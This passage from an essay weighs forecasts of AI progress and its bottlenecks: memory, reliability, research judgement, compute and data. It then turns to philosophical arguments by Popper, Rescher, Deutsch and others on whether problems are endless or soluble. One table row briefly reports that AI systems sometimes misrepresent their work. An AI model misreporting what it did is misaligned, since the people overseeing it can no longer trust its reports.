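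In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%", according to *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026). If Newman is right, the remaining 20 or 30 per cent will grow as researchers work on it, whereas on the opposite view it could be a single fix. The percentage can't settle the question, because it depends on Brockman already knowing how much work AGI requires in total.

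### Extended reasoning and memory

In another 2023 essay, *Process vs. Product*, Newman argued that language models learned from finished books and working programs, not from the writing and debugging that produced them, so they would have trouble with work that requires exploration and revision. GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573. Newman thought developers would have to train models on the process, perhaps separately for each skill, and called language models a side track on the way to AGI.

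He also listed ways he might be wrong, one of which was that language models would become able to talk themselves through a complex task step by step, perhaps with suitable training. He was fairly sceptical of this, but it is close to what happened. Developers trained reasoning models such as R1-Zero by rewarding whole attempts at a problem, so he was right that the process needed training, but he underestimated language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, compared with seconds in 2023.

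Newman's doubt about how anyone would grade a million novels to train an AI novelist has held up better. In a 2026 interview published by Sana Labs, Mollick described AI's long-form fiction as terrible, with clichés and weak plots. He also said that reasoning models had brought a sudden leap, but that most of the time AI's abilities just keep improving.

Newman's other main doubt was about long-term memory, which he knew of no argument that more neurons and more data would give language models. In March 2026, van de Ven, Wang and colleagues (2026) still described models as fundamentally limited in accumulating experience. Developers can teach a model new facts by changing its weights, but this tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They can also put the facts into the text the model reads, which doesn't change the weights but teaches the model nothing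 permanent. Van de Ven's group proposes combining the two methods through separate memory modules.

### Scoring the lists

Mollick's December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing lists more weaknesses than the three candidates for the next bottleneck. He thought models read medical images too poorly to replace doctors, were too agreeable to replace therapists, and still made things up too often for work that requires complete accuracy. Sceptics of AGI commonly name six unsolved research problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into subtasks, and those into further subtasks), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Some say language models have made no progress on any of the six.

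| Prediction or missing ability | Date | Outcome by late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman: complex work requires training on the process | 2023 | Largely right | Rewards for whole attempts produced reasoning models |
| Newman: language models are unlikely to reason their way through complex work | 2023 | Mostly wrong | Research tasks of hours to days (Chan and colleagues) |
| Newman: larger models will not gain long-term memory | 2023 | Right so far | Models still do not accumulate experience (van de Ven and colleagues) |
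| Newman: models lack judgement and taste | 2023 | Still true of open-ended research | Graders rejected both papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues |
| Newman: AGI will take decades | 2023 | Too early to score | – |
| Mollick: memory and real-time learning | December 2025 | Still missing | As for Newman's point about memory |
| Mollick: no use where work requires complete accuracy | December 2025 | Probably still true | Systems sometimes misrepresent their work (Chan and colleagues) |
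| Mollick: physical action, medical images, disagreeing with users, running a vending machine | December 2025 | Too vague to score | No task or pass mark |
| Six problems: continual learning | No fixed date | Still unsolved | As for Newman's point about memory |
| Six problems: reliability | No fixed date | Still unsolved | At OpenAI, people intervened in over half of agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks |
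| Six problems: no progress on hierarchical planning | No fixed date | Probably wrong | Tasks of several hours contain many subtasks |
| Six problems: video, data efficiency, generalisation | No fixed date | Too vague to score | No agreed level counts as a solution |

Most of the checkable weaknesses Mollick described were real, and several have lasted. Identifying them was a modest achievement, since any user could see that a chatbot forgot earlier conversations. He was also describing AI as he found it, and he expected AI companies to overcome some of these limits without much warning. With less than a year of evidence, we can tell little about whether he was right.

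Newman correctly identified weaknesses in AI models but didn't judge well how long they would last. He thought memory and extended reasoning were both serious obstacles, and developers made far more progress on extended reasoning than on memory. Models also went from doing tasks that take seconds to doing tasks that take hours while the memory problem remained, so memory can't have been the bottleneck for those tasks. It may still be the bottleneck for jobs that require learning over months.

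### Three candidates for the next limit

Continual learning is the most popular candidate for the next bottleneck. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more hopeful. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody knows how much of the gap developers could close by giving models better notes and longer context windows to read them in.

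Reliability is a different kind of limit because gradual improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it completes such a task 90 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and correct some mistakes. Such a jump in completed tasks would fit the view that progress comes from many small gains.

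The main candidate for the next bottleneck in AI research is judgement about which questions and methods are worth pursuing. Results from Anthropic and from Kirgis's experiment are mixed on how good AI's judgement is, but Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed, at least in some situations. Choosing between ideas that people have already proposed may be easier than thinking of a good one, so AI could relieve only part of this bottleneck.

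### Power, chips, data and latency

Another way to forecast is to ask which input will limit progress first. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, given constraints on electric power, chip production, data and latency. Latency is the delay as signals pass through a neural network and between chips, which sets a minimum time for each training step. Epoch concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took, would probably be feasible. It expected power and chips to become limits before data and latency.

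Two years later, experts are still forecasting how much power will be available. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected large data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024. That total would serve many companies and uses, so it doesn't show how much power one training run could get.

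Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. The shortage is likely to matter more in fields such as biology, where checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment. Forecasts of which input will run out are reliable only if developers keep using the inputs in roughly the same way.

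### Four frictions

In the same paper, Chan and colleagues name four frictions, all known limits, that might stop AI progress from accelerating once AI systems do most of the research.

The first is *diminishing returns*, because ideas get harder to find. Chan's group describes software quality, A, with the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, E is research effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much progress extra effort brings. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes growth 31 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months,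 after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

This calculation leaves out the other frictions and is sensitive to the returns to research effort, λ/β, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals for two of them extend well below 1. Ho and Whitfill's correction for experimental compute would put all three central estimates below 1. The past data may also overstate the returns to software research, because computing power was growing at the same time. But most such estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise the estimated returns.

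*Compute and data* are the second friction. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That is enough for 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's systems. With that many workers, experiments would be the scarce input. The dispute over Whitfill and Wu's two estimates shows how little anyone knows about whether more workers could make up for fewer experiments.

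There is even less evidence on *hard-to-automate tasks*. Davidson's model allows for acceleration despite them, but nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will slow the rest.

*Slow processes* are the last friction. A large training run can take three months or more, over twice the five weeks in which a year's progress is supposed to happen. Progress that fast would be impossible if each advance had to wait for a new large run. Developers may be able to keep improving an existing model after its main training, or train new ones more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far either method can go.

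### Errors in both directions

Expert forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved 5. A score of 14 per cent would have meant solving about 2, so the 19-point gap between the 2026 forecast and the result was a difference of about three problems.

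Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a broader comparison. At the end of 2024, 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress, made predictions for the following year:

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
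| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

In Planned Obsolescence, another forecaster reviewed her predictions for 2025 and found that they were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue. An argument like Patel's would suggest the opposite, since models that can't learn on the job should be more impressive than useful.

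Epoch AI thinks forecasters got the cybersecurity test wrong partly because they stressed how hard it was instead of extending the trend in scores. On software repairs, though, some forecasters reasoned from how fast scores usually rise and predicted scores that were too high.

Dates for AGI are harder to check. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" moved from 2027 to 2028, but neither date has been reached, so nobody can yet say which was wrong. Accuracy over one year doesn't help much either. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the next year about as accurately as people who expected it later. Someone may predict next year's test scores correctly and still be wrong about how much the tests leave out.

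## Must every solution raise new problems?

Researchers in AI, as in any field, have met only a finite number of limits, so past experience can't prove that another will always follow. The claim that problems never run out therefore needs an argument about how knowledge grows. Several philosophers have offered one, mostly with natural science in mind.

### Questions that grow out of answers

Immanuel Kant observed in his *Prolegomena* (1783) that every answer we get from experience "begets a fresh question". A child who learns that apples fall because the Earth attracts them can then ask why bodies attract one another. Kant wanted to explain why people take up metaphysics. They look for a complete explanation, but experience only leads them from one thing to the next, so they start to think about the soul, the universe as a whole and God. He treated the endless series of questions as a familiar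 fact and did not try to prove it there.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2003), in *Epistemology*, explained how answering questions might raise new ones. Every question has presuppositions. "What is the ether made of?" presupposes that there is an ether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. In Rescher's terms, a question arises once people accept all its presuppositions, and it dissolves when they give one up. New knowledge supplies new presuppositions, so people can ask questions that nobody could ask before. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, gives the example of Julius Caesar, who could not have known that his sword contained tungsten because nobody in his time had the concept of tungsten.

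Rescher concludes that answering a scientific question always raises further unanswered questions, which he calls the Principle of Question Propagation. If he is right, science has open questions at every stage. He points out that this is a weak limitation, since each of those questions may still be answered later.

The argument has three steps:

- An answer gives people something new to presuppose.
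- They can then ask a question that they could not ask before.
- Nothing they already know answers it.

The first two are hard to dispute, because anyone who learns a new fact can ask why it is so. The third is doubtful. Rescher himself mentions the 1995 Boston telephone directory, which contains only so much information. A reader who finds a Mr Adams in it can then ask for his number, but that is on the same line. Rescher replies that such cases are very special, and that natural science is different because it deals with nature in general terms. This is plausible, but it does not prove that science could never be finished. In *Epistemology*, his argument that there will always be open questions depends on Kant being right.

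A new theory can also make old questions unnecessary. When physicists gave up the ether, they no longer had to ask about its composition, structure or origin. Newton's followers stopped asking what keeps a body moving at a steady speed in a straight line. A theory could therefore remove more questions than it raises, and the number of open questions could fall for a long time even if it never reached zero.

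Rescher's two books are also hard to reconcile on this point. In the later one, he argues that nobody can ever settle whether our knowledge is complete, because we cannot measure the unknown in advance the way explorers could measure the blank parts of a map. But if we knew the Principle of Question Propagation to be true, we would know that our knowledge is incomplete. His later argument seems safer, because he leaves open whether the questions ever end and claims only that we could not be sure if they had.

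### Popper's schema and the orbit of Mercury

Karl Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, described the growth of knowledge with a short schema:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem, TT is a tentative theory that might solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors from the theory by criticism and tests, and P₂ is the new problem that results.

Mercury's orbit is a good example. It is an ellipse that slowly turns, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that the ellipse turned faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). This discrepancy was P₁. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier proposed that unknown matter near the Sun, perhaps a planet, was pulling on Mercury. He had good reason to try this, because he had predicted Neptune's position from similar irregularities in the orbit of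 Uranus. Astronomers looked for such a planet for decades, including during eclipses, but never confirmed one.

In 1915 Albert Einstein solved the problem with general relativity, a new theory of gravity. It adds this angle to each orbit:

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the longest diameter of the orbit, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds a century.

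General relativity also passed later tests, but it raised new problems. It implies that a heavy enough star can collapse until its density becomes infinite and the equations stop working, and physicists have had great trouble reconciling the theory with quantum mechanics. These problems are P₂, and nobody could have stated them in 1859. Popper measured progress by how much deeper and more unexpected P₂ is than P₁. By that standard Einstein's theory did very well, whereas finding another planet would have raised only familiar questions.

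Popper qualified his claim in this text, writing that new problems emerge "as a rule" and that solved ones "tend to" produce others. He also applied the schema to living things. A species that reproduces successfully may become so crowded that parents and offspring threaten to suffocate one another, and it then needs a way to scatter its young. The species' success creates this problem, whereas stars had been collapsing long before Einstein.

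Popper's later lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968) makes a stronger claim, that every new construction brings unexpected problems. His main example is arithmetic. He believed that people invented the counting numbers, but nobody decided which of them would be prime. Nobody planned Goldbach's conjecture either, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (10 is 3 + 7, for instance). Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for over two hundred years when Popper wrote. The example explains well how people can be surprised by something they made, but it doesn't show that the surprises go on for ever when the thing they made is less rich than arithmetic.

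### Where Kuhn and Laudan think problems come from

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that most scientists spend their careers on puzzles, which are problems that their paradigm, meaning their shared theory and methods, leads them to expect they can solve. An anomaly is a result that contradicts what the paradigm led them to expect. Mercury's orbit was a problem for Newton's theory for half a century, but astronomers treated it as a puzzle, and Kuhn notes that no one seriously questioned the theory because of it.

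On this account, researchers get their puzzles from the paradigm, and anomalies appear where nature does not fit it. A precise paradigm makes small misfits visible. Astronomers could notice the unexplained 43 arcseconds a century in the precession of Mercury's orbit only because they had a very accurate theory of the planets, so their success exposed a limit of Newton's theory.

Kuhn thought that no paradigm that supports research ever solves all its problems. The few that seemed to, such as geometrical optics (the theory of light rays in lenses and mirrors), soon stopped producing research problems and became tools for engineers. Researchers leave a field when its problems run out, so the fields that remain active would have open problems whether or not problems are endless. This weakens the popular argument that problems must be endless because every active field has some.

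Larry Laudan defended a different view in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). According to the commentary *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, he held that science aims to solve cognitive problems, which are either empirical or conceptual. Empirical problems are about the world, while conceptual problems are about the theories themselves, which may be vague, contradict themselves or clash with other well-founded beliefs. For example, Newton's critics objected that he could not explain how the Sun attracts a planet across empty space, however accurate his predictions were.

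Laudan also counted an unsolved empirical problem as an anomaly for a theory only if a rival theory had solved it. Mercury's orbit would then have become an anomaly for Newton's theory only in 1915, when general relativity explained it. So in his view a theory can acquire problems because a competitor succeeds, or because people change their minds about something else. *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"* replies that more traditional accounts already include, or can be made to include, his supposedly new class of anomalies that need not refute a theory.

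Neither Kuhn nor Laudan gives a reason why problems must continue. For Kuhn, they would stop if a paradigm fitted nature perfectly. For Laudan, the theories would also have to fit one another. Laudan usefully weighs problems by their importance as well as counting them. Suppose every solution raises one new problem half as serious as the one solved. The series never ends, but after ten solutions the remaining problem is less than a thousandth as serious as the first.

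### Deutsch on errors and gaps

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that problems are inevitable because our knowledge will always contain errors and gaps. He uses "problem" to mean a conflict between ideas, such as one between a prediction and an observation. His argument requires that the errors and gaps never run out and that they eventually cause conflicts. He separately claims that problems are soluble.

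The first claim is very likely true of human knowledge as a whole, but it is less convincing about each part. People could be wrong about any particular belief without being wrong about all of them, and the multiplication table up to ten probably has no errors left. Anyone with a particular aim needs only some parts of human knowledge, and those parts may be good enough.

Rescher gives a reason to doubt the second premise. In his example, a thirsty man drinks white grape juice, thinking it is lemonade, and it quenches his thirst. His mistake makes no difference to his purpose. Rescher thinks many mistakes must be harmless in this way, since creatures that learn by trial and error would otherwise have died out before they learned anything.

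Deutsch's answer, that people keep doing new things, is a good one. Newton's theory was slightly wrong about time, and for over two centuries this did no practical harm. Then engineers built the Global Positioning System, which finds a position by timing radio signals from satellites. The satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, which only relativity explains. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so without a correction the system would soon have been useless. The old error mattered once people had a new goal, so Deutsch's argument is strong for a civilisation that keeps taking on new tasks, but much weaker for one task that stays the same.

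### Checkers

The famous problem of who would win at checkers if neither side made a mistake did come to an end. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that the game would be a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one. The computers first worked backwards from the end of the game and found the correct result for all of the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forwards from the opening until they reached those positions. To prove that a player can force at least a draw, they had to check every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each, so they could skip most positions.

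People invented the rules, just as they invented the counting numbers in Popper's example, and nobody planned for the rules to lead to a draw. But the number of positions is finite, so the surprises in them must also be finite.

If the proof is correct, the problem of making a program that never loses an ordinary game of checkers is solved, though a sceptic could worry about a bug in the software. A defender of endless problems could point out that the proof raised new questions, but they don't affect someone who only wants such a program. One is which of the positions that the computers skipped are wins. Another is what happens on a board with ten, twelve or fourteen squares on each side, and this kind of question never runs out because there is no largest board.

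### Could the great discoveries run out?

The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that scientists may already have made most of the great discoveries in fundamental science. In his view, evolution by natural selection, the structure of DNA, quantum mechanics, relativity and the big bang are broadly correct, and each can be discovered only once. He thinks what remains is mostly detail, applications and speculation that nobody can test. Horgan doesn't deny that new questions will arise, but in Popper's terms, he expects each new problem (P₂) to be less of an advance on the problem before it (P₁).

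The usual reply to claims that science is nearly finished is that people have said so before and been wrong. In 1880 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond listed seven riddles of the universe, several of which he thought nobody would ever solve. The zoologist Ernst Haeckel answered in a popular book that science had practically solved all but one. He based his confidence on the conservation of matter and force, but within a few years Einstein had shown that mass and energy are equivalent, and physicists had to revise that law.

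Past failures should make anyone cautious about such a forecast, but they don't show that it must always fail. Europeans were wrong many times about where the last unknown coast was, and eventually there was none left. Horgan's supporters like this comparison with exploration. Rescher rejects it because we can measure the Earth's surface but not how much there is to know. If Rescher is right, neither Horgan nor his critics can know how much science is left to do.

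Discoveries since 1996 don't settle the matter either. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which few of them had expected and nobody has fully explained. Critics can call this a great discovery, while Horgan can say that it adds to the big bang theory without replacing it. Ian Hacking's 2012 introduction to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes the big bang theory as "full of outstanding problems pursued as normal science", a description both sides could accept.

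### Questions and obstacles

Much of this dispute depends on two claims that are easy to confuse:

- At every time, there is some question that nobody has answered.
- For a given goal, there is at every time some obstacle that nobody has overcome.

A solution can leave questions unanswered without creating a new obstacle. Doctors ended the natural spread of smallpox in 1977 with a vaccine whose origin historians still cannot fully explain, and nobody had to explain it to stop the disease. Similarly, there are infinitely many multiplications that no one has done, but none of them is an obstacle to someone who knows long multiplication.

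Some open questions are even more trivial. Rescher shows that if everyone is ignorant of something, there must be a fact that nobody knows. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only people in the world, and Ann does not know one fact and Bob does not know another. Then neither of them knows the two facts together. The argument is valid, but Ann and Bob may be able to remove this ignorance by talking to each other.

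The philosophers give far more support to the first claim than the second. Kant expected natural science to keep making discoveries without ever revealing the inner nature of things, but he added that science does not need this knowledge for its explanations. Rescher says we can find out whether our knowledge is sufficient for our immediate purposes, but never whether it will answer the questions that grow out of them. Popper asks how well each theory solves P₁, and a theory can solve it completely and still lead to P₂. For example, physicists can ignore collapsing stars when they predict where Mercury will be next year.

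Kuhn supports the first claim for fields where people still do research, but his example of geometrical optics counts against the second. Laudan is committed to neither, since he thinks science progresses when it solves more problems, or more important ones, than it creates. Horgan accepts the first claim but doubts that the new questions will lead to much. Deutsch comes closest to supporting the second, because he expects both practical dangers and theoretical puzzles to keep appearing. However, he is describing a civilisation whose aims keep growing.

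An open question becomes an obstacle only if researchers cannot reach their goal without answering it. Residual connections, for example, let researchers train much deeper networks without a full explanation of why these shortcuts helped.

For some goals, the two claims coincide. If scientists want to understand everything, which Kant thought people long to do, each open question is by definition an obstacle. Some aims in AI also can never be completed, such as making each year's model better than the last. A company with that aim will always have more to do, even after it reaches all its current goals.

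## Can every problem be solved?

Deutsch claims that problems are soluble as well as inevitable. If he is right, researchers could in principle overcome every limit except those that the laws of nature impose. How reassuring this is depends on what he means by "soluble" and how strong his argument is.

### Deutsch's argument

The argument is about physical transformations, which are changes from one state of things to another, such as turning ore into steel. *Book Review*, a reader's summary of *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes the central passage in full. In numbered steps, it runs:

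1. Suppose people could never achieve a certain transformation, whatever knowledge they had.
2. That fact would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it.
3. All regularities in nature have explanations.
4. The explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
5. So the laws of nature would forbid the transformation.

It follows that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge". To conclude that people can solve their problems, Deutsch needs one more premise:

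6. People are able to create the right knowledge.

According to Nat Eliason's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls a problem soluble if the right knowledge would solve it. A problem can be soluble even if people find that knowledge too late or never find it. If an asteroid destroyed a civilisation that had not yet learned to deflect asteroids, the problem would still have been soluble.

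*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the worry that this is a tautology, because it seems to mean that we can solve a problem if we know how to. The argument does have a little more content than that, since it implies that the right knowledge could bring about any transformation the laws of nature allow. But it doesn't help us predict when a problem will be solved.

### Accidents, laws and scarce resources

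Some things will never happen even though no law of nature forbids them. A common example in the philosophy of science is a solid gold ball a mile wide. Probably nobody will ever make one, but only because gold is scarce and nobody has a reason to try. Physics does rule out a ball of pure uranium-235 that size, because it would explode long before anyone finished it.

Deutsch accepts this distinction. He restates his argument in *Constructor Theory* (2012), which proposes to rebuild physics on statements about which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A task may be possible even if nobody ever performs it, or if people lack the knowledge or wealth to perform it. It is impossible only if some obstacle *must* remain, whatever anyone learns, and a true statement that such an obstacle exists would express a law of nature.

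This repairs the argument, but if every permanent obstacle counts as a law, the conclusion is nearly true by definition. Deutsch acknowledges that the repair also depends on laws being more than summaries of what happens, which some philosophers deny. The premise that all regularities have explanations is a good working rule for scientists, but nobody has shown that it is always true.

Deutsch holds that even our best theories may be false. In a Physics Today review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Barnum (2012) objects that this undermines some of Deutsch's confident conclusions about quantum theory. The objection applies here too, because engineers relying on theories that may be false can't be certain whether an obstacle is a law of nature.

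Scarcity can make a task impossible if the task comes with a budget. Deutsch's own wording allows for this, because it covers transformations "in a given time with given resources". He gives the example of turning hydrogen into gold. Suppose a lab has half a kilogram of hydrogen and wants a kilogram of gold. It has to make the missing half-kilogram out of energy, and by Einstein's E = mc² this takes at least

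0.5 × (3 × 10⁸)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁶ joules

That is about as much electricity as Britain uses in two weeks. The laws of nature prevent a lab with less energy from doing it, however much its staff know, but a lab with far more energy perhaps could. Similarly, it may be possible to build an AI system that learns permanently from experience, but impossible to build one by 2028 with the chips available then.

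The universe's starting state is a harder case. In ordinary physics, the laws describe how things change, and the starting state is a separate fact. If people could never do something because the universe began with too little of some ingredient, the barrier would be that fact rather than a law. Deutsch calls a task "pharaonic" if it includes finding the materials rather than having them supplied, after the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. He agrees that whether people can do such a task depends partly on local conditions. He hopes that constructor theory will one day explain the starting state too, so that barriers of this kind would follow from laws. But he has not derived this, and until somebody does, initial conditions remain a gap in the argument.

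### Undecidable problems

In 1936 Alan Turing proved a result that seems to refute Deutsch outright. He showed that no program can solve the *halting problem*. As Serious Science explains, each instance of this problem consists of an algorithm and an input to it, and the question is whether the algorithm, run on that input, will ever stop. The proof is short:

- Suppose a program called Tester always gives the right answer.
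- A programmer uses it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary reads the text of any program and asks Tester whether that program would stop if it were given its own text.
- If Tester answers that it would stop, Contrary runs for ever. If Tester answers that it would run for ever, Contrary stops.
- The programmer now gives Contrary its own text. If Contrary stops, Tester must have answered that it would run for ever. If Contrary runs for ever, Tester must have answered that it would stop. Tester is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

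The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but somebody may still work out the answer for a particular program by studying it. Programmers also avoid the difficulty in practice, for example by stopping any program that has run for an hour.

Some particular questions may be out of reach too. According to the University of Edinburgh's *IADS Lecture 30* (2025), Turing's theorem implies that for any given machine there are yes-or-no questions in mathematics that it cannot answer. The lecture also presents the logician Kurt Gödel's dilemma that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. Deutsch thinks a computer could do everything a brain does, so he seems to have to accept that there are such unsolvable problems.

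Deutsch has two answers. One is that proofs and computations are physical processes, so the laws of physics determine what anyone can prove. *Book Review* illustrates this with a fantasy in which there is a person for every whole number, all able to move infinitely fast. Together they could check every case of a problem that no real computer can settle. Actual physics forbids this, so solving undecidable problems is among the things that the laws of nature rule out. His other answer is a maxim he contributed to Edge's *Deutsch's Law*: "Every problem that is interesting is also soluble." He adds that inherently insoluble problems are inherently boring.

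The answer from physics is consistent, but it makes "problems are soluble" a narrower claim. A mathematician who wants to know whether an equation has a solution won't care whether logic or physics prevents them from finding out.

The maxim is less convincing. If Tester existed, it would settle Goldbach's conjecture. A programmer could write a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes, then use Tester to check whether the program ever stops. Most mathematicians would find such a tool interesting. Deutsch could reply that by a problem he means a conflict between ideas, and that Turing resolved this one by proving that no such tool can exist. That is a solution of a kind, but an engineer who is told that her problem is soluble will expect more than a proof that it can't be done.

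### Problems that take too long

Because of the combinatorial explosion, a computer can solve some problems in principle but not in any useful time. Suppose an engineer designing a system can include or leave out each component. She wants the best combination, and the only way she knows to judge one is to test it. Her computer tests a billion combinations a second.

| Components | Combinations | Time to test them all |
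|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Each extra component doubles the time, but the table shows the limits of only one method, and with more knowledge the engineer may find a better one. If the engineer discovers that each component helps or harms the system regardless of the others, about a hundred tests are enough for a hundred components. A quantum computer could also help, because it needs roughly the square root of the number of steps for searches like this one. At the same speed, it would finish the search for a hundred components in about two weeks, though two hundred would again take trillions of years. Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, takes this as evidence that the difficulty of a problem depends on physics. He writes that a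 problem classed as intractable by a mathematical theory "may still be easily soluble".

Some problems, however, are provably hard for every method an ordinary computer could use. One is playing checkers perfectly on boards of any size. Schaeffer's team solved the standard board, but the time required for the worst positions grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. For any given amount of time and equipment, some board is too large. Under Deutsch's definition, the laws of nature forbid finding perfect play on that board within those limits.

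But people seldom need perfection. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, although nobody has solved chess. If a good answer is enough, the infeasibility of a problem is therefore often a minor obstacle, though it remains a serious one for anyone who needs a guaranteed best answer.

### Minds that cannot grasp the answer

So far the argument has been about what knowledge could achieve. Some philosophers doubt that people can create all the knowledge they would need.

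In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky separated *problems*, which the human mind is equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which it is not. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires turning at prime-numbered junctions, because it cannot form the concept of a prime. The human mind is also a product of biology, and Chomsky thinks its particular structure lets us understand some things easily and probably prevents us from understanding others.

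In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called such a limit *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. The property need not be supernatural, and a different kind of mind might find it simple. McGinn thinks we are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. We find consciousness only through introspection and brain tissue only by looking at brains, and he sees no way to get from either to a concept that would connect them.

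Deutsch replies that human beings are universal explainers. The idea comes from computing, where one general-purpose machine can run any program that any other can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain is general in the same way. A person may be too slow or forgetful to follow some ideas, but can make up for that with writing, computers and help from others. *Book Review* summarizes this as the claim that no idea is beyond humans in the way that trigonometry is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch concludes that artificial scientists, if anyone builds them, will never have a concept that humans are inherently unable to understand.

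He may be right, but this does not follow from the facts about computers. A clerk could carry out by hand every step of a program that checks a proof without understanding any of the proof. McGinn could therefore accept that the brain is a universal computer and still deny that we can form every concept. Universal explanation is a separate conjecture. The best evidence for it is that people have come to understand quantum mechanics and the inside of stars, which were of no use to our ancestors on the savannah. If human understanding has a limit, it is far beyond what our ancestors needed to survive.

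On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cited a literacy survey that put 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in the lowest group, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked Deutsch whether they could explain quantum computing. The survey measures what people can do now, and many in that group may have had little teaching. It therefore doesn't refute a claim about what people could learn, though it does show how far their current abilities can be from that.

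Neither side has a decisive test, because researchers can't tell a permanent mystery from a problem that nobody has solved yet. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, the interviewer, John Horgan, mentioned the physicist Edward Witten's opinion that consciousness will always remain a mystery. Deutsch answered that "nothing worth understanding" will. He could therefore dismiss any permanent mystery as not worth understanding, just as the word "interesting" in his maxim lets him dismiss an unsolvable problem as uninteresting.

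People may be able to use an answer without understanding it. Anyone can use a program that relies on the solution of checkers, even though nobody can survey the trillions of positions behind it.

### "Creative Blocks" and existing AI systems

Deutsch applied these ideas to AI in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks". In its opening, which is on the Oxford Martin School's website, he claims that artificial general intelligence must be possible because of a deep property of the laws of physics, and that the field had made "no progress whatever" towards it in six decades.

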